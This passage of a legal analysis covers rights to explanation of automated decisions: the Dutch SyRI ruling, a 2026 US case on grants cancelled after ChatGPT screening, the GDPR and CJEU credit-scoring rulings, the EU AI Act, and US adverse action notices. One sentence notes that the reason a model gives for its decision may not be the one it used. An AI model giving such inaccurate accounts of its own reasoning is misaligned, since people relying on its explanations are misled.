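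The groups relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life for a legitimate aim, but must strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the SyRI legislation failed to strike this balance because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. It was also impossible to check whether SyRI was singling people out for being poor or having an immigrant background, even though the authorities had used it only in "problem districts".

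Besides the secrecy, the judges criticised the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project. They declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. They did not order the government to disclose the risk model, and they left open whether other safeguards could have made up for the secrecy. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

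The Dutch ruling protects people at an earlier stage than the Houston one. A risk report did not itself take away anyone's benefit, and an authority could not use it as the sole basis for a penalty. But the judges held that the report still had a significant effect on a person's private life.

In all three cases, the main obstacle was that someone refused to reveal the model. Northpointe and SAS knew how they calculated their scores, and the Dutch government said that its model was simple. A one-page scorecard would have caused the same trouble if its owner had kept it secret. The cases therefore offer little direct guidance on a neural network that its own developers cannot explain.

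### Grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

A more recent US case did involve a large neural network. In 2025 the new administration set out to end federal support for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, a unit under the president, reviewed the grants of the National Endowment for the Humanities. One of them pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", with the answer limited to fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes as related to DEI. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, with form letters that cited the president's agenda.

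In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the grant cancellations were unlawful. The government had argued that any discrimination against particular viewpoints came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that government employees had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers wholesale, so the government was responsible for those answers. According to *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, she ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and permanently barred it from enforcing them.

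McMahon based her ruling on freedom of speech, equal protection and the unit's lack of legal authority over the grants. She did not rule that ChatGPT was too opaque to use. Her December 2025 order is more relevant to the duty to give reasons. The government had produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them explained how anyone had chosen the grants. McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, and the roughly 3,700 documents that followed, together with testimony, revealed the use of ChatGPT. An agency that uses a model to reach a decision can therefore expect to have to disclose that it did so, and how.

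The judge could decide the case from the question put to ChatGPT, its answers and the employees' failure to review them, without knowing anything about the model's weights. The case would have been harder if the employees had used a carefully tested model for a lawful purpose and still been unable to say why it picked one grant over another.

### A public model that nobody understands

None of these judges had to decide whether a benefits authority may lawfully stop payments to anyone whom a large neural network scores above 0.80 for fraud, if the authority publishes the network's weights, code and training data.

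Smith's definition of accuracy is the best argument that publishing the network would satisfy due process. A claimant with a score of 0.83 could have an expert run the network on her file and confirm the result. If the authority had her income wrong, she could correct it and see whether the score fell below 0.80. Loomis could check his answers but not how they affected his score. The air traffic controllers needed samples to retest, but did not have to understand the chemistry. Publication would also let researchers test the network for discrimination, which nobody outside the Dutch government could do with SyRI. If the network proved to be a crude measure of fraud, that probably would not make it unconstitutional, just as it did not for EVAAS.

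The best argument on the other side is that repeating the calculation still gives the claimant no allegation to answer. The rule that Smith applied entitles an employee to know the cause of her dismissal in enough detail to show any error. A list of weights hardly counts as a cause, unless the only possible error is one of arithmetic. The advisory division of the Dutch Council of State went further, warning that an authority that relies even partly on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its decisions, because the people using the system do not understand why it found a link. The Hague judges quoted this advisory opinion but did not turn it into a rule.

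The authority could not safely copy the model's own explanation of its decision. *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) points out that the reason the model gives may not be the one it used. The authority would risk offering a justification made up after the event, which the duty to give reasons is supposed to prevent.

The authority could give the more honest reason that the network has performed well in tests and gave this claimant a high score. That might justify looking into her case, but it is a much weaker reason to stop her benefit, since it concerns people with similar files and not anything she did. Bradley made a similar point about COMPAS, which can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk individual. Publication would therefore largely meet a right to check the score, but would not by itself meet a duty to justify the decision.

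An authority could avoid much of the difficulty by following Bradley's requirement of independent reasons. It would use the network only to choose which files to examine, and an official would stop a benefit only on evidence that the claimant could dispute. In Europe, the authority might still have to justify selecting her file, as the Dutch government had to with SyRI.

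## The right to an explanation in European Union law

The human rights treaty behind the SyRI ruling binds states, so it is of little direct use to someone refused credit by a bank. In the European Union she can turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018 and has special rules for decisions made by machine. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those rules entitled her to an explanation of the refusal. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, ruled that they do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right to an explanation and imposes duties on companies that build or use credit-scoring systems, but lawmakers have postponed most of those duties to December 2027.

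### Which decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to what lawyers call an automated decision, one that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's economic situation, health or reliability. One of the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a lender's software automatically rejects every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 15 per cent, and nobody looks at the file, Article 22 applies.

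The rules on automated decisions cover those made without meaningful human involvement, whatever kind of model is used. They apply to a simple scorecard that refuses loan applicants automatically, but not to a large neural network whose score a loan officer weighs against the rest of the file before deciding. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the officer's involvement must be more than a token gesture, such as clicking "approve", and the officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

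Article 22 has three exceptions. A company or authority may make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender would normally rely on the contract or on consent. It must then let the applicant have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which matters most to life and health insurers. A company may use such data for automated decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

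Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards. The duties to inform people are in Articles 13, 14 and 15. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from the applicant, such as on an application form. Article 14 covers data obtained from someone else, such as a credit bureau. Article 15 lets the applicant request the information herself, including after a refusal. Where there is an automated decision, all three articles require the lender, in the same words, to give the applicant "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to tell her how significant the processing is and what consequences it may have for her.

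### The dispute over what "meaningful information" means

In 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision. In their view, people had a right under the GDPR only to the general kind, which they called a "right to be informed".

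They first argued that the word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 but not in Article 22. The recital says that a person should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision, but recitals only help lawyers interpret a law and cannot create rights by themselves. The omission also looked deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding text and the negotiators had left it out.

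Their other argument was about timing. A lender has to provide the information under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so it can describe only the system in general. Article 15 repeats the phrase, and Wachter and her colleagues thought that it should have the same meaning there. They added that "envisaged" consequences lie in the future, so the word would be an odd way to refer to a refusal that had already happened.

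Later in 2017, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the binding articles already contain the right, because meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and must let her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

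They also rejected the distinction between the system and the particular decision. Someone who knows exactly how a system works and what data went into it can work out why it produced a given result. For example, an applicant refused by the lender's three-unit network can calculate her own 35 per cent if she has the whole formula and knows that she has both missed payments and high card use. She can also see that 20 of those points come from the combination.

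That argument works best for models small enough to describe completely. A lender with a network of several thousand units can only give the applicant a summary, perhaps that the network uses payment history and card use and rejects people above a certain risk. The summary would be accurate but would not tell her why the lender refused her. For large networks, Selbst and Powles therefore needed their point about purpose, that information is not meaningful if she cannot use it to contest the refusal.

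The timing argument is also weak when an applicant makes a request under Article 15 after the lender refuses her, because the decision already exists and the lender can look up the result. The shared wording is the only reason not to give her a specific answer. Recital 71 is less helpful to her than it first appears, because it refers to an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment". This could mean that she is entitled to an explanation only once a human has reviewed her case.

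### When a credit score is itself a decision

Before the CJEU reached this question, it had to deal with companies that said they made no decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, calculates scores and sends them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a person the CJEU calls OQ after a poor score, and OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the result. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

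In December 2023 the CJEU ruled, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to start, continue or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a bank would almost always refuse a loan if the applicant's score was too low.

The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit bureau would not have to give the applicant any information about its logic. The bank would have to, but it generally could not, because it would not know how the bureau had calculated the score. Houston's school district was in the same position with the teacher ratings it bought from SAS. The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle, so a person is protected without having to object. A bureau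 whose scores count as decisions must therefore fall under one of the exceptions.

Whether a lender relies on a score strongly enough for the score to count as the decision is a question of fact. If a bureau ran the three-unit network and the lender refused everyone the network rated above 15 per cent, the bureau's score would be the decision. If the lender's staff also checked each applicant's income and savings, and accepted a third of the people above the threshold, the score probably would not count as the decision. Cases in between will be harder to settle, and an applicant seldom knows how often a lender departs from the score. SCHUFA has since redesigned its score.

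### A refusal over ten euros a month

The case that settled the right to an explanation began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the decision. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more than it already had.

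D&B lost in October 2019. The court found that CK could not understand her score just from being told that D&B had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". D&B provided nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so because it thought D&B had already complied. CK then sued the city, and the Vienna administrative court asked the CJEU what D&B had to disclose.

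The Vienna court had reason to distrust D&B's account. The information CK had received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court recommended giving CK the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to produce a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

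In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced in their own case. The applicant therefore gets the specific explanation that Wachter and her colleagues had said the GDPR lacked.

The CJEU reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles did, that people cannot properly contest an automated decision, or even give their point of view on it, unless they understand the reasons for it. The judges also compared how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful". The Dutch word is closer to "useful" and the Polish to "important", while the English and German words suggest information that is both intelligible and of some value. The judges concluded that the information should be all of these things. They cited recital 71 as support for their reading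 of Article 15.

### What the explanation has to contain

According to the CJEU, the person must receive an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The word "actually" excludes an account that sounds reasonable but does not match what the model did. D&B could not just say that it had weighted CK's data equally. If the assessment sent to the operator differed from the one shown to her, D&B also had to explain how it had arrived at the one it sent.

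The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. A company does not have to disclose its full algorithm to the person affected, but it should find a simple way to tell her the criteria it relied on. She must be able to understand which of her personal data it used.

The CJEU added that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of this duty, so a bank cannot deny a refused applicant an explanation on the grounds that its neural network is too large for anyone to explain.

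The judges suggested that, for credit profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed that companies could offer such explanations, while believing that the GDPR did not require them.

The lender could explain its three-unit network's decision to the refused applicant in several ways. The CJEU has not ruled on explanations worded like these, so the assessments below are based on its general standard.

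| What the lender tells the applicant | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| The formula with its three ReLU terms | No. It is complete and correct, but few applicants could read it. |
| "We gave your payment record and your card use equal weight." | No. It is easy to read but false, since one mark adds 7 points, the other adds 3, and the two together add another 20. |
| "We refused you because of missed payments." | Doubtful. The network accepts people who have only missed payments. |
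| "We refused you because you have both missed payments and high card use, which put your risk at 35 per cent. Our limit is 15. Without the missed payments it would have been 8 per cent, and with low card use 12." | Yes. She learns which data counted, how they combined, and which changes would have led to acceptance. |

The last explanation is also easy to produce, because the lender only has to run the network again with one entry changed. It can do this even if none of its staff understand the network. The ruling therefore requires a lender to be able to explain results, but does not require it to use an interpretable model.

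This becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. With 300 yes-or-no entries, the lender can test 300 single changes and 44,850 pairs of changes for each applicant. Perhaps no single change would reverse the refusal but 200 of the pairs would. The CJEU did not say which of these pairs the lender should mention, so the lender might choose the most useful ones or the ones least likely to cause trouble. If one pair included the applicant's postcode, the lender would have a motive to mention a different pair.

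Naming one or two changes may also fall short of the CJEU's more general standard, which requires that the applicant understand which of her data the lender used. An applicant who learns that she would have been accepted with a lower card balance knows how to improve her chances, but she cannot tell what else counted against her or whether any of it was wrong. A list of the data used, together with the changes that mattered most, might satisfy both parts of the judgment.

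The lender might instead describe its network by a simple rule, but wherever the rule and the network disagree, the applicant would receive a reason that was not "actually applied" to her. The judgment contains no margin of error. Read strictly, it requires a lender to give a true and readable account of each refusal to anyone who asks, and a network should not make automated decisions if the lender cannot do this. Courts may be more lenient, since they would probably tolerate some simplification in a human official's reasons too. Some critics doubt that explanations produced by technical methods serve the legal purpose at all.

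### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

D&B's other defence was secrecy. A recital to the GDPR says that the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but that this should not lead a company to withhold all information. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes the information contains a trade secret, or personal data about others, must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a country cannot fix the outcome of such cases in advance.

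In the EU, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, and its staff are bound by professional secrecy. The authority could inspect D&B's formula, recalculate CK's score and compare the result with what D&B had told her. This arrangement would have helped Eric Loomis, because neither he nor the judges in his case could see how COMPAS worked.

CK may never be able to verify her own score. The Houston judge thought teachers needed a way to verify theirs, and the Vienna court's expert took a similar view. The CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation she could understand, but left the authority or court to decide whether she would see the formula or the list of other people's scores. She can at least check the data about her, because Article 15 separately entitles her to see them. To check anything else, she depends on officials having the time and skill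 to test D&B's explanation. Recalculating a score is straightforward, but finding out whether a short explanation of a large network is fair takes more work, because a company can leave out a great deal without saying anything false.

### Credit and insurance under the AI Act

A lender can avoid much of this by giving a loan officer the final say. If the officer really decides, there is no automated decision under Article 22. The information duties apply "at least" to automated decisions, so there is some room to argue that they cover other decisions too, but the CJEU's ruling concerned automated decisions. An applicant would have a much weaker claim if an officer refused the loan with the network's 35 per cent figure on the screen.

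The AI Act also covers such cases. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, many of which are listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, shows that the rules on creditworthiness also concern businesses other than banks.

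The list has notable gaps. Its entry on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and no entry mentions car or home insurance. A driver who pays more because an insurer's model raises premiums for night driving would have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

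One could read "interpret" in two ways. On the less demanding reading, a loan officer might interpret a score of 35 per cent correctly if she knows that about 35 of every 100 applicants with this score default, how accurate such scores have been, and that they are unreliable for people with short credit histories. She would not need to know why this applicant received that score. On the more demanding reading, she would have to know that it resulted from the combination of missed payments and high card use.

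The wording supports the less demanding reading. The instructions have to describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", which would make little sense if every system needed that ability. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what overseers may take into account, and requires overseers to have abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A provider could therefore meet both articles with an opaque network if it tested and documented the network well and gave the people using it the means to override it.

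There is still a practical argument for the more demanding reading. The right to override a score is of limited use to the officer if she cannot tell when the score is wrong. If she knows that missed payments were decisive, she may notice from the file that they all fell within a stay in hospital, and override the score. If she sees only "35 per cent", she has to guess which facts the score already reflects. She might count the same missed payments twice, or overlook something that was not in the network's input.

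Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024), *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person affected, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

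Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the right also covers refusals that an officer bases on the network's score. It adds little for fully automated refusals, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR now does. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses on the Austrian social ministry's website, says the right is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. The CJEU reasoned similarly about the right to contest a decision.

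How much a refused applicant would learn under Article 86 depends on what counts as a main element of the decision. The lender might write that its officer consulted a risk score, that the score was 35 per cent against a limit of 15, and that the officer refused the application for this reason. This describes the system's role accurately but leaves out the applicant's missed payments and card use. A court could follow the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR and decide that an explanation is not meaningful if it does not explain the score. But Article 86 does not refer to the system's logic, and a lender could argue that lawmakers would have used the GDPR's wording if they had wanted the logic explained.

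Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act require output that trained staff can use, and Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision afterwards, but none of the three requires an interpretable model.

### Whether the right under Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. For systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, it postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Articles 13 and 14 in Section 2, to 2 December 2027.

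The amending regulation does not change the text of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, on supervision and remedies. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 also stayed the same, as the Future of Privacy Forum's chart *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since that day.

It is much less clear that anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The right concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which has always been part of the Act and names credit scoring.

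The bank's second argument, which looks stronger, relies on Article 111, which deals with older systems and which the European Parliament and Council of the EU also rewrote. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the rules of Chapter III apply, the AI Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. For credit scoring, the date is most naturally read as 2 December 2027, and every credit model in use today predates it. Taken literally, Article 111 therefore exempts the operators of these models from the whole Act, including Article 86, apart from the outright bans on certain practices.

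A bank that put its network into service in November 2027 could keep using it indefinitely without owing borrowers an explanation under the AI Act, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Banks periodically retrain their credit models on new data, and it is uncertain whether this alone would count as a change of design. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those used to assess benefit claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but banks' credit systems have no such deadline.

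An applicant could object that the exemption in Article 111 was not meant to cover explanations. The recital on that article is about giving providers time and sparing them new certification for systems they already sell, and explaining a refusal to one person requires neither redesign nor certification. But the article refers to the regulation as a whole and to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a court would have to read an exception for explanations into it.

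Article 26(11), in Section 3, requires deployers to tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists it among the rules that would get new dates. If Article 86 already applies, applicants have a right to an explanation of systems that the AI Act does not yet require anyone to tell them about. Until December 2027 at least, the GDPR gives a refused borrower a much stronger basis for seeking an explanation than the AI Act does.

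### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package of changes to EU digital laws, known as the Digital Omnibus. The new version of Article 22 would list the conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the narrower interpretation in the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision is not "necessary" if less intrusive means would work. The new wording would make it easier for a bank to refuse loans automatically, although the bank would still have to explain the refusals.

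Member states did not support the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, reported in March that changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone from the Council's first compromise text. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), an industry statement in the German parliament's lobby register, complained in April that the second compromise was practically the same as the current Article 22 and missed the chance to make the rules on fully automated decisions fit for the future.

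The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes proposed changes on pseudonymised data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention any changes to Article 22. This is consistent with the earlier drafts, though a news report may not list every amendment. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February.

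The Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating only after that, and the Commission's version of Article 22 could still return in the talks. In late November the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, was still defending the package and insisted that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). For now, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's two rulings on automated decisions still apply.

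## The duty to give reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A lender in the United States must give reasons for refusing credit whether a neural network, a scorecard or a loan officer made the decision. Unlike a European lender under the GDPR, it cannot weaken this duty by giving an officer the final say. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to cover race, religion, age and other characteristics. A federal rule, Regulation B, sets out the details. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the rule, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011.

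### When a lender owes a notice

Regulation B requires a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses an application, closes a customer's account or worsens its terms. According to the official comments reprinted in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*, a bank must also send a notice when it refuses to extend the term of a business loan. A card issuer must send one when it closes an account because the customer has moved out of its area, unless the credit agreement provided for this.

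The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on these notices. If it refuses credit, it can put the reasons in the letter or tell the applicant she has a right to ask for them. If some information is missing but the lender has enough to decide, it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusing her.

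### What makes a reason specific

Under Regulation B, the lender must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that relies on a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and may not omit any that was a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is obscure. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which a lender has to disclose if that is why it refused the loan.

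When a lender uses both a model and a loan officer to decide on an application, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the model's threshold and an officer then refuses her, the lender must give her the officer's reasons. If her score falls in a grey zone between approval and refusal, and an officer refuses her after reading the file, the lender must give reasons from both the model and the officer's review.

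A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The duty is much easier to meet than the European one because the lender can name a factor without saying what would have changed the result.

The CFPB describes two ways of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. For example, a scorecard might give an applicant 20 points for her payment record and 10 for her card use. If people who just passed average 45 and 30, she falls short by 25 and 20, so her payment record ranks first. If all applicants average 50 and 45, she falls short by 30 and 35, so her card use ranks first. If the scorecard had a dozen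 factors and the lender had room to list only four reasons, the choice of comparison could determine whether she is told about a particular factor.

Both methods rely on a separate score for each factor. The lender's three-unit network has no single score for card use, because the effect of card use depends on the applicant's payment record. The CFPB also accepts any method that produces substantially similar results, but its commentary does not explain how to judge similarity for a model without separate scores. Lenders that use such models need another way to divide the result among the inputs, such as Shapley values.

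### Two letters to the same applicant

The refused applicant, who has both missed payments and high card use, might receive this letter:

> We cannot approve your application because it did not reach the minimum score on our credit scoring system.

This is true but inadequate, because Regulation B specifically rules out a failing score as a reason. An adequate letter could be almost as short:

> We cannot approve your application. Our principal reasons are:
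>
> - missed payments on your existing credit accounts
> - a high balance on your credit card compared with its limit

The complete notice would also tell her that federal law prohibits credit discrimination and name the agency that enforces the law against this lender.

A letter that mentioned only missed payments would probably not meet the legal requirement, because card use was also a principal reason and the lender must include it.

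Even the adequate letter omits her predicted risk, the lender's limit, and the fact that neither problem alone would have led to a refusal. She might reasonably think she has to fix both, although paying down the card would be enough. The letter also gives her no way to check the network. Unlike the first letter, it does show her which facts to dispute if her credit file is wrong.

### The separate disclosure of a credit score

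If the lender used a report from a credit bureau, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), also requires it to tell the applicant so. If it used a credit score too, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her credit. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) discusses sample letters that lenders can use to send the information required by both laws together.

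The key factors cannot replace the lender's own reasons, because they explain the bureau's score and not the refusal. Suppose the bureau gave the applicant a low score mainly because of her short credit history, which is not an input to the lender's network. A letter that listed only "short credit history" might satisfy the FCRA, but it would give her a false reason for the refusal. She might wait two years for her history to lengthen when she could have paid down her card.

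### Guidance on complex algorithms, and its withdrawal

The rules on scoring systems date from a time when lenders mostly used scorecards. The CFPB addressed opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which gives the CFPB's view of how agencies that enforce federal consumer law should interpret it. The CFPB concluded that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately. Under this interpretation, a lender that cannot find the reasons for its network's refusals cannot lawfully use the network to refuse people.

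Regulation B includes ten sample forms, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002—Sample Notification Forms*, and some contain a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said that lenders could not simply tick the closest item on the list if the real reason was something else. This matters more for models with unusual inputs, because the lists cover traditional ones such as income and payment history.

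The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, on subjects including medical debt and overdraft fees, so the withdrawal does not show that the agency had changed its position on algorithms.

After the withdrawal, ECOA still requires lenders to give reasons, Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific, and the commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual ones. None of these contains an exception for complex models. However, lenders no longer have a clear official answer to a question they might dispute, and they may reasonably expect less pressure from the CFPB.

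The circulars never bound the courts. A borrower's lawyer can no longer cite them as the CFPB's current view, but can make the same argument from the statute and the regulation. A lender might reply that the commentary allows various methods of choosing reasons, so a good approximation should be enough. This is a serious argument about how accurate the reasons must be, but it does not help a lender that cannot give any reasons.

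State enforcers can also rely on the text, but they have less federal support. On the same day, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 interpretation of the states' authority to enforce the federal Consumer Financial Protection Act. A state that wants to act against inaccurate notices may find it safer to use its own consumer protection law.

### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

Lenders have also had reason to examine how their models work to find out whether the models disadvantage a protected group. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral rule has unequal effects on a protected group, so a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. Its defence was that the practice met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably achieve as well by less unequal means.

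Suppose a lender's network refuses applicants who have both missed payments and high card use, and accepts everyone else. If 10 per cent of applicants in one ethnic group and 30 per cent in another have both, the network accepts 90 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second. The lender can measure this gap without looking inside the network. Knowing that the combination causes every refusal helps staff check whether a fairer model would predict as well. For example, they could test whether using average card use over a year narrows the gap without losing accuracy. But they could also train hundreds of alternative networks and compare the results without understanding any of them, so the law encouraged lenders to look inside a model but did not strictly require it.

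The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July 2026, removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The CFPB now reads ECOA as prohibiting a neutral criterion only if a lender uses it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. If a lender's network refuses more people from one group, the lender now has less reason to find out why.

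The effect of the CFPB's changes to Regulation B on lenders' liability for disparate impact depends on the loan and the state. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, warns that the federal Fair Housing Act and state lending laws may still impose this liability. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home, so the changes matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states without a similar law.

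The new rule does not affect the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, strongly opposes the rule, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the parts of the regulation that the rule leaves unchanged. Lenders must still give reasons to every applicant they refuse, whatever group she belongs to. But the notice would not reveal a disparity between groups. An applicant from the second group would read about her missed payments and card use, but would not learn that the network refuses people from her group three times as often.

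### The argument over disparate impact

The CFPB's case rests mainly on the wording of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It gave great weight to the Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which concerns the effect of an action, whatever its motive. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and so on. The Federal Reserve Board relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote disparate impact into Regulation B, but the CFPB thinks such reports cannot make up for the missing wording.

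The CFPB also argues that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies, which ECOA is supposed to prevent and which may be unconstitutional. It adds that the old rule could burden AI developers and users, and so hold back models that might extend credit to more people.

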